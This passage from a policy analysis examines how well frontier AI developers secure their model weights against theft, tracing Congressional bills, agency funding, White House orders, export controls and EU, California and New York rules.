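| Amazon | Protection for weights, as part of "appropriate safeguards" | Tests that demonstrate a critical ability | Not established | Not established | Not established |

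Whether a theft would break a company's security promise depends on how the promise was worded. If a criminal gang copied the weights of each company's best model, Anthropic would clearly have failed, because it promised in its ASL-3 standard to protect against organised cybercrime. OpenAI could reply that it had followed every practice on its list and had never said the list would stop a gang. Google DeepMind could say that it had only made a recommendation, and that its rivals hadn't adopted it. Amazon could argue that its safeguards had been appropriate to the risk it knew about.

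The companies also mostly judge their own compliance. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies it compared, but it counted internal oversight and plans that a company only intends to carry out. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, although the board can reverse that decision. This process may work well, but it gives outsiders no independent evidence that the company met the security standard.

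### Does detail help attackers?

OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes in order to protect safety or intellectual property. There is a reasonable case for this. An intruder who knows the rate limit on outgoing data can stay just below it while copying the weights, and one who knows which teams are exempt from two-person approval can target their laptops. A company that admits it can't stop criminal gangs may also encourage them to attack it.

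These are good reasons to hide settings, exemptions and unfixed flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide when a standard took effect, who audited the lab, or whether it passed. A foreign intelligence service gains almost nothing from knowing the name of an audit firm. The case for naming the attackers a standard is meant to protect against is less clear, but Anthropic has named them, and a capable state will probably look for a lab's weak points whatever the lab publishes.

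OpenAI could report on the security of its weights the way it reports on its safeguards against misuse. It publishes who tested those safeguards and how the tests went, but keeps the working attacks private because details of its filters could help people get around them. Similarly, if an outside team started with an ordinary employee's access and failed to copy a model after six weeks of trying, OpenAI could publish that result. This would be especially useful because outsiders can test a model's filters through a normal account, but can't legally test the defences around its weights without permission.

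### Does acting alone cost too much?

AI Lab Watch criticises the companies but accepts part of their argument about competition. It thinks a company that adopted SL5 alone would become less competitive, although winning favour with the US government might offset this. A lab therefore has a decent excuse for not promising SL5 while its rivals hold back. The excuse is much weaker for the High standard if that standard really is close to SL2, since many companies reach SL2 for ordinary commercial reasons.

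Competition also explains weak security promises better than vague ones, because a company that fears falling behind could publish a short, exact list of the attackers it will stop. Vague promises probably make the competition worse. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't easily prove how secure it is, so its rivals will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners and may do the same. An auditor that all the companies trusted could reduce this problem without publishing anyone's defences.

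The Astra episode shows that a leading developer can slow down by itself for a few weeks. It is only weak evidence about SL4 or SL5, which would slow research for as long as the controls were in place.

A common rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stronger security, at least among the companies it covered. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but how much depends on the security level it would accept. A rule set at SL2 would cost it very little, while SL4 would require expensive hardware and slow its research.

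## How to trace money and action from Congress

Congress would have to approve a federal security rule for AI developers or any large programme to help them protect their labs. By late 2026 it had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance against the theft of AI by foreign states, but had not specified a sum for the work. It had also provided money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests commercial AI models. That money is for tests and standards, and probably does little to make model weights harder to steal.

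### From a bill to a payment

Both chambers have to pass a bill in the same form before the president can sign it, and most bills never get out of committee. Sponsors therefore often try to add their proposals to a large law that Congress passes every year. For lab security, the usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has eight divisions, with the funding tables in Division D and that year's intelligence authorisation act in Division F, so an order to the NSA and the money for it may be far apart.

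Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts, and the committees publish explanatory statements on how agencies should divide it. An agency then commits its share by hiring people or signing contracts. Federal fiscal years start on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

| Stage | Where to look | What to look for | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
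| Bill | The text and status on Congress's website | Deadlines, reports to Congress and any sum | Treating a sponsor's announcement as a law |
| Authorisation | The signed law, its funding tables and the explanatory statement | A sum tied to the provision | Assuming that an order comes with money |
| Appropriation | The appropriations act and its explanatory statement | "No less than", which sets a floor, or "up to", which sets a ceiling | Counting a ceiling as a payment |
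| Spending | Later budget submissions, contract records and job adverts | Obligations, which are firm commitments to pay | Counting next year's request as this year's spending |

Budget submissions are long, but their layout makes them easier to search. For example, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has one exhibit for programme increases and cuts, which shows what the agency wants to change, and another for direct obligations, which is closer to what it spends.

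Bills also expire. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce anything that hasn't become law by then.

### The playbook bill and the law that passed

In June 2025, four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems against theft. The NSA would have to visit developers' facilities, interview experts and work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from states. RAND, which runs several federally funded centres, fits that description.

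The bill's most ambitious part would require the NSA to identify any levels of security that labs couldn't reach without substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. This would give Congress an official view on whether labs need that involvement to reach SL5, as RAND suspected in 2024. The bill authorises no regulation. It also authorises no new funding, according to *Review* (2025) from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks security bills.

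Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill that November, as FedScoop reported. In January 2026, a database of AI legislation still listed the House bill as not enacted, and in February it listed the Senate version, S. 3202, the same way.

Meanwhile, Congress had passed a less substantial provision on the same subject, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025.

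| | Playbook bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves it covers | States and other well-resourced groups | States |
| Subject | Weak points at developers and data centres, what is worth stealing, and defences | Much the same, with sabotage and the supply chain added |
| Secure government project | The NSA must analyse one | Not mentioned |
| Work with developers | Required | Optional |
| Deadlines | Reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days | None |
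| Public version | Required | The NSA may publish at a classified level |
| Money | No sum | No sum |

Section 6601 lacks the playbook bill's deadlines, which makes compliance harder to check. If Congress had enacted the playbook bill on the same day as section 6601, the NSA would have owed it a final report, with a public version, by mid-September 2026. The NSA can also satisfy section 6601 with a classified document shared with a few labs, so the lack of a public document doesn't prove that the agency did nothing.

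### Tracing section 6601 to dollars

Section 6601 is a good provision to practise on because it is law, it concerns theft from developers, and it is short.

1. **Read the text for a sum.** There isn't one. The section adds a duty to an older law on the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, so the two have to be read together. It also lets the NSA provide computing resources to outside partners, which could become valuable in-kind assistance, but it doesn't say how much or require any.
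2. **Check the rest of the law.** The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes selected AI provisions, and none of them funds security at a private lab. Since the summary is selective, an analyst should also search the funding tables for the name of the NSA centre.
3. **Check the intelligence budget.** U.S. Congress' *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 refers to a classified schedule that sets the authorised amounts and has the status of law. An outsider can't tell whether it includes money for the guidance.
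4. **Look for an appropriation.** Most intelligence money is in the defence appropriations act, which doesn't give the NSA's budget. There is no public figure for the Artificial Intelligence Security Center.
5. **Look for work.** Published guidance, meetings with developers and new staff would all be evidence that the NSA had spent something. They wouldn't show how much.

The right entry for section 6601 is therefore "ordered by law, amount unknown". Recording it as zero would be wrong even if Congress provided nothing extra, because the NSA's staff still have to do the work. If 20 people spent a year on it and each cost $250,000, the NSA would use $5 million of staff time that could have gone to other work. Congress deserves some credit for ordering this, but less than if it had also provided the $5 million.

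### What Congress was considering for fiscal 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee went further in its next annual bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which it sent to the full Senate in May 2026. Section 701 would require the NSA centre to run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI developers. This would help because a lab can't easily find out on its own which of its employees a foreign service has approached.

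The pilot covers only developers and infrastructure companies that already serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The definition also requires a participant to be a "United States citizen", which is an odd test for a company and may need redrafting. The NSA could choose participants partly by how many cleared staff they have, which favours companies that have already paid for clearances. The pilot couldn't set security standards or best practices.

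The pilot would also start slowly, because the NSA would have 180 days to set it up. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the pilot could begin as late as the end of June 2027, and the NSA might not report on whether it worked until the end of March 2030. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 before then.

Section 701 includes no dollar amount. The bill does include some public amounts, such as $568 million for the account that pays for central management of the intelligence agencies and $514 million for CIA pensions. Because the bill also deals with AI security, a careless reader could mistake either amount for new spending on it.

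The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies about spies. The committee says it has "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in this area, and that faster security clearances or one-time access to classified information would help a great deal. This direction is in the report, not the bill, but such directions can still carry weight. In the fiscal 2026 explanatory statement, Congress told the executive branch to comply with the directions in that year's Senate report.

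Other parts of the bill are easy to miscount:

- Section 704 would have the NSA centre offer researchers a test-bed, including for testing models before release. This is mainly help with testing.
- Section 605 would send intelligence staff to technology companies to gain experience, which they would bring back to their agencies. The government would probably benefit more than the companies.
- Section 811 would widen the criminal law on economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. It might deter some thieves, particularly employees who live in the US, but it wouldn't strengthen any lab's defences.

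None of this was law when the committee reported it. By mid-October, the full House had passed the wider defence bill for fiscal 2027, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Two newer bills had made less progress. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Defense Department's large AI contractors. The reporting might usefully show how developers protect models that the government relies on, but contractors would spend nothing on the guidance unless they chose to follow it. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, introduced in June, aims to improve coordination on securing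 AI systems in general. An analyst should put both bills on the lowest rung of the ladder until a chamber passes them.

### CAISI's money and where it goes

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so Congress funds it through the appropriations act for commerce, justice and science. The fiscal 2026 act is Division A of Public Law 119-74, as the House Science Committee (2026) notes in a briefing for a budget hearing.

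The explanatory statement for that act directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. In April 2026, a group of House members asked for more NIST funding and described the same item as "$10 million allocated" to CAISI, which presents a maximum as a payment (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Adding the $10 million, the $55 million and NIST's $1.85 billion total would be a worse mistake, because each amount is part of the next.

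NIST's own figure for CAISI is slightly different. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a starting level of $11.0 million and a request of $28.0 million for fiscal 2027.

| Body | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Amount identified for securing private labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in the explanatory statement; $11.0 million as NIST's starting level | $28.0 million requested | None |
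| NIST, including CAISI | $1,847.1 million enacted | $854.0 million requested; $1,299.8 million in the House committee's version | None |
| NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center | No public figure | No public figure | Unknown |

The requested increase would more than double CAISI's budget, but it is mainly for testing. Gates and Szakal list research on harnessing and "securing the potential of commercial AI systems", tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and analysis of Chinese models. The word "securing" could mislead someone who searches the document for lab security. The government can learn how dangerous a theft would be by testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but the test doesn't make the theft harder. Some of CAISI's work might help labs fix weaknesses, so an analyst could count that part as in-kind assistance if CAISI reported it separately.

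IFP estimates that the jobs the government has already given CAISI would cost up to $84 million, three times the $28 million request. The main items are hiring experts, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress, and sharing results with industry and other countries, so even full funding would mostly pay for knowledge about models. The request is also less than a fifth of the low estimate for what Anthropic alone spends on security.

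The request is still decent evidence that the administration values CAISI's work, because it asks for another $17 million for CAISI in a budget that cuts most of NIST. The Office of Management and Budget puts the total cut at $993 million, but about $663 million of that is local projects that members of Congress had added for fiscal 2026, including construction at outside institutions. NIST's laboratory programmes would lose $115 million, or 14 per cent. A request provides no money, however, and the House committee's version gives the laboratories slightly less than the administration asked for. The laboratory total won't show whether Congress agreed to the CAISI increase, so anyone tracing it should look for CAISI by name in the final explanatory statement.

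### Security for the government's own systems

Headlines about defence bills can suggest that Congress has given AI labs much more money than it has. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reports that the fiscal 2026 NDAA directs billions of dollars to cybersecurity at defence and intelligence agencies. The agencies may use some of this money to track hackers who attack AI labs, but it is for the agencies' own work.

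The same law has two AI security provisions for the Defense Department. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI that the department uses, covering risks such as tampering with training data and unauthorised access. Section 1513 requires the department to set physical security and cybersecurity rules for buying AI systems. The Congressional Research Service treats both separately from section 6601, which is about theft by states.

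Section 1513 might still improve lab security indirectly. If the department refuses to buy from a developer with weak protections, the developer has to decide whether the contract is worth the cost of improving them. The developer would pay first and might recover the cost through its prices. To count this as lab security, an analyst would need to know whether the requirements cover the developer's own copies of the weights, which are the easiest targets, or only the copy that the department uses.

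### Hearings and letters

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the US 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Former officials told the committee that the intelligence agencies need to put more resources into protecting AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier developers as well as government secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies.

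These witnesses had no budgets to commit, and the hearing took little more than an afternoon and some staff time. Its main value is that committee members can't later say they weren't warned. Defense One reports that the White House has told agencies to help protect advanced AI but hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it has for quantum technology. One way to judge the hearing is by whether the committee's next bill creates such a framework or adds counterintelligence staff for AI.

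Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the autumn. He asked for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to get their model weights, and for details of their current defences, according to *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. These are good questions, since developers publish very little about attempted thefts. But one member can't force a company to answer without a committee subpoena. As reported, Khanna also didn't ask what the companies spend on security.

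Letters like these take a congressional office a few days of work. They matter more if the member publishes the replies, names the companies that refused, or uses what they learned to write an amendment. An analyst should ask Khanna's office for the replies and each company for the date it answered. A refusal to give even a yearly count of serious attempts would be hard to justify on security grounds.

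### What a classified budget could hide

The Senate Intelligence Committee gives only one large public number for fiscal 2027, the administration's request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program. The details are in a classified annex, which could include a programme to protect labs. The lack of a public budget line is therefore only weak evidence against a small programme.

It is much better evidence against a large secret programme. A $20 million team would be about 0.02 per cent of the request, and nobody outside would notice it. But Nevo thought government-owned SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion spread over five years would be $4 billion a year, or almost 5 per cent of the request. Congress would have to cut other secret programmes noticeably or raise the published total, and builders, chipmakers and power companies would all know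 that construction was under way.

A medium-sized programme is the hardest case. It would probably leave some of these traces:

- **Instructions from committees.** The intelligence committees often publish directions to agencies while keeping the amounts secret, as the Senate committee did with its strategy for briefing AI companies. The same applies to defence spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers more than $1 trillion and is a sensible place to search for the NSA centre, AI security or model weights. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November, so the final wording could change.
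- **People and buildings.** Labs would need more staff with security clearances and rooms that meet the government's standard for secret material. Both tend to show up in job adverts and building plans.
- **Company accounts.** A listed developer would probably have to tell investors about government support large enough to affect its results. It could leave out a few million dollars.
- **Contract records.** Agencies publish many of their contracts, although they can keep sensitive ones secret. Section 803 of the Senate's bill would require agencies to use secure systems for spending intelligence money, which might leave fewer of these records in public.

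A legislative aide, unlike a journalist, could ask their senator to check whether the classified annex includes money for protecting private AI developers. The Senate Intelligence Committee says that any senator may review the annex under Senate rules. The senator couldn't publish the amount, but would know whether to press for more.

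## What agencies gave and what the law required

Agencies can help a lab without new money from Congress, because they already employ people who know how foreign spies and hackers work. They can offer threat intelligence, testing, vetting or technical advice. This in-kind help can be worth much more or much less to the lab than the agency spends on it. Suppose the FBI warns a developer that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers. The FBI already has the intelligence, so the warning takes a few days' work and carries some risk of exposing a source, but it might prevent the theft of the developer's best model. An agency could also spend millions of dollars testing that model for dangerous abilities and leave the weights as easy to steal as before.

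The cost to the agency is a better measure of what the government was willing to pay than the value to the lab is, though that value better indicates whether the lab's weights are safer.

### What the AI Action Plan promised

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has one recommendation aimed directly at lab security. It calls for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insider threats and other risks. The recommendation is one sentence long and has no budget or deadline, so almost any contact between an agency and a lab could count as carrying it out. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the plan's emphasis on lab security because it thinks labs can't yet protect their weights and secrets from China or other rivals.

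Other parts of the plan might also help labs:

- **High-security data centres.** Agencies are to write standards for centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which sounds like SL5. The centres are for military and intelligence work, but a developer could adopt the same standards.
- **A centre for sharing threat information.** The Department of Homeland Security is to set it up for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Whether AI developers benefit depends on whether they can join.
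- **Supply chains.** The plan says data centres' power and telecommunications should be free of technology from foreign adversaries. This would make sabotage harder, probably at the builders' expense.

None of these items comes with a sum of money. The clearest public progress is on standards, where NIST's July 2026 workshop covered SL3, SL5 and AI data centres. An agreed standard saves each lab from writing its own, and it costs the government little because the labs pay for the buildings and hardware.

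### The NSA's advice and CAISI's tests

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is the most obvious source of help against foreign spies. On its website, the NSA lists theft of models and training data among the dangers that the centre's field of work covers. The Washington Times (2024) expected a successful partnership with AI companies to resemble the NSA's work with cybersecurity companies to root out foreign hackers. Such a partnership would be valuable to a lab because the NSA can see attacks abroad that no company can.

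The centre's most relevant public document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, came out in April 2024, before the Action Plan. Its co-publishers were the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied agencies. The document advises organisations to isolate stored weights and harden the interfaces that give access to them. This advice directly helps protect weights, but the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by others. A frontier developer's security team probably knew most of it already.

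By August 2026, much of the NSA's visible work with developers was about how well their models could hack. Defense One (2026) reports that the agency was talking to companies while it helped write classified tests of this ability. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's dealings over AI and encryption to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA may also be giving labs intelligence about spies, which it would have good reason to keep secret. But a meeting between the NSA and a lab isn't necessarily about protecting the lab.

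In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering tests before release and other research. CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies get expert testing and the government gets an early look at their models, but neither benefit makes the weights much harder to steal.

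CAISI's position then became much less secure. KEYT, carrying a CNN report, says the White House told the centre to delete its May announcement, stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. Much of the industry wanted CAISI as its main contact, while some officials wanted testing to go through the NSA. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that officials at the centre, by then renamed, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

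This dispute could weaken lab security even though it is mainly about testing. If an engineer finds signs of a foreign intrusion, the lab needs to know which agency to call and whether the person who answers has the authority to help.

The companies also help each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. Its director told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that the forum runs a channel for sharing threat information and has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. Spread over nearly three years and six members, $10 million is a little over half a million dollars per member per year, which is less than the average cost of one Anthropic employee, and some of it went to evaluating models. The sharing channel may be worth far more than the grants, because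 an attacker who fails at one lab will probably try another.

### The secret framework of August 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it contains no programme for securing a lab's weights. Its section on frontier models directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

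The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. This suggests that companies care a good deal about a few weeks of delay, even when no rule requires it.

White House officials met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the finished framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies would see the details. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

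The leaked details are mostly about reviewing models before release. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says the framework leaves out open models and encourages companies to share other models as close to public release as possible. Semafor says the government is asking for the most powerful models 30 days before release. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither mentions a standard for protecting weights.

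The companies seem to give more under this arrangement than they receive. They provide access and perhaps some delay, while the government assesses the model and helps them choose trusted partners. The companies may have commercial reasons to take part. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that they were pitching ideas in order to keep receiving federal contracts. Tucker also reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

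One clause of the order does concern theft, making the government's access subject to suitable protections for cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These protections prevent some of the risk that access would add, but they don't reduce the existing risk at the lab. The added risk is small if officials test a model through an account on the developer's own computers, but larger if they receive a copy of the weights, because foreign spies could then try to steal it from the government too. A congressional office could ask which kind of access the framework allows.

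The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Labs should benefit a little, as they do from Anthropic's Glasswing programme. The order provides no new money for any of this. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with whatever money Congress has already provided.

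### What the September advisory was worth

The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation gives practical help beyond its three recommendations. It explains how Chinese companies route requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. It also describes warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and subscriptions that are used far more than their price would suggest. It lists which American models the agencies think each company copied.

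Frontier developers probably knew a lot of this. Anthropic had described campaigns by three of the six companies earlier in the year, and the data on suspicious accounts belongs to the developers. The agencies named the other three companies and added their judgement that the Chinese government was probably aware. They also marked the advisory for unlimited sharing, so smaller developers and cloud companies could use it.

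The cost to the government was probably low. If 15 analysts at $250,000 a year spent four months on the advisory, their time cost $1.25 million. Collecting the intelligence may have cost much more, but the agencies presumably wanted it for other purposes too. Companies would carry out the recommendations at their own expense. Altering answers to suspected distillers could be costly for a developer, because some of the suspects will be honest customers.

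The agencies also want developers to share intelligence about these campaigns with each other. In June, Meserole had asked for clear guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export-control law. Such guidance would cost the government little and would help against theft as well as distillation. Without it, a lab's lawyers may advise the lab to say nothing about an attack.

### British help

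Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was one of the four allied agencies behind the NSA's 2024 guidance, so British officials have given at least some advice on protecting weights. Britain is better known for testing models. Meserole notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve a complex simulated hacking exercise. Such results help a developer judge how dangerous a stolen model would be.

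Even this help depends on the US government. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. Keeping a model from outside testers could slightly reduce the risk of a leak, but fewer experts would examine it.

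| Help | Who received it | Protection for weights | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and allied guidance, 2024 | Any organisation that runs AI systems | Direct, for those that follow it | Staff time |
| NIST work on standards | Labs, testers and data-centre companies | Indirect, if labs adopt the standards | Small, from NIST's existing budget |
| CAISI testing | At least five developers | Very little | Part of a budget of about $11 million in fiscal 2026 |
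| August 2026 framework | Companies with strong hacking models | Unknown, but probably little | Unknown staff time |
| September 2026 advisory | AI and cloud companies | Hardly any | Perhaps $1 million to $2 million, plus intelligence collection |
| British testing | OpenAI, among others | Very little | Not established |

### The export rule that never took effect

The Biden administration came close to making developers pay for the security of some weights. In its last full week, in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule rationed exports of advanced chips, but it also put export controls on the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Almost no model had reached that threshold at the time. A company based in the US or a close ally could store such weights in many other countries without applying for a licence if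 it met security conditions for its computers, buildings and staff.

These conditions set a level of protection, which the government could enforce with the usual export-control penalties. However, they applied only to copies of weights held abroad. A developer that kept all its weights in the US could have left its security unchanged, even though the copies at its headquarters and main data centres might be the easiest to steal.

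Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for some of the security conditions. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It objected mainly to the burden on American companies and the treatment of friendly countries as second-tier partners. Those objections applied mostly to the limits on chips, but the announcement covered the conditions on weights too. Some developers may have paid lawyers or begun preparing, but the rule never forced them to buy any security.

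Thirteen months later, Commerce used export controls on a frontier developer for a different purpose. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. The Harvard Law Review notes that it was unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

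Coleman says the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fable returned to customers the next day.

The government imposed this cost with a single letter, but it mainly concerned misuse through normal accounts, so it doesn't belong in a total for lab security. It does show that the government can act quickly against a developer when it thinks a danger is urgent, though the government has not used that power to demand better protection of weights.

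### Europe's duty to protect models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to keep model weights secure. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. American developers have to comply if they offer such models in Europe.

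The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives more detail. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker they mean to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. Signatories must then put suitable measures in place, and can replace those on the Code's list with their own if they achieve the same goal. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

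An earlier draft of the Code set SL3 as the minimum. The final version doesn't specify a security level, but the attackers it requires developers to plan for are fairly close to those in SL3. The main gap is state attackers, which it doesn't name. Developers must include "other expected threat actors" in their security goals, so one that tells investors it expects state espionage should find it hard to leave states out, although the Code lets it write the goal itself.

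OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Two months earlier, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had excluded threats from insiders who could get access to the weights. Under the Code, Anthropic would presumably have to cover at least some of those insiders.

The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Signatories send it their safety frameworks and reports on their models, but don't have to publish them in full. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, more than the high estimate of its annual security spending. A fine that large is enough to change a developer's budget if the developer believes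 the Commission will impose it.

### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

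A developer must also follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. This is useful, but it gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company writes that two people must approve every request for access to the weights, and another writes that it uses appropriate controls. If both let an employee copy a model alone, California has a much easier case against the first.

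SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model's weights and use them for its own research, and the developer might never have to report the theft.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of this size matters mainly for the bad publicity it would bring.

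New York's RAISE Act is now similar to SB 53. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, but Governor Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

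| Rule | Level of protection | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Security conditions for some weights stored abroad | Commerce Department | Export-control penalties | None; withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| EU AI Act and Code | "Adequate"; signatories name their attackers | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026; no fine established |
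| California SB 53 | None; disclosure, and a duty to follow the company's own framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force; no penalty established |
| New York RAISE Act | None; mostly disclosure | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |

The laws have probably had some effect even without fines. For example, the framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with them gives more detail about security than its Astra system card. But writing such a document costs a company little. Better evidence that companies have paid for security would be a control that one of them introduced because of these laws, or a product that it held back from Europe because the security wasn't ready.

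### Should the state pay, require or stand back?

RAND sets out four ways to organise security for frontier AI. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or authorise developers whose models federal agencies want to use. An industry group could certify companies that meet its rules. Or companies could regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence and expertise. Federal policy in 2026 is closest to the fourth, although little of the documented help protects model weights.

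Executive Order 14409 says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Supporters of this approach worry that rules will slow American companies and go out of date. Meserole, who says he isn't lobbying for any policy, argues that new AI abilities don't require new kinds of security practice, and that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones. His argument is reasonable for SL2 and much of SL3, where the controls are familiar and companies mostly need to apply them thoroughly, but weaker for SL5, which needs hardware that doesn't exist yet.

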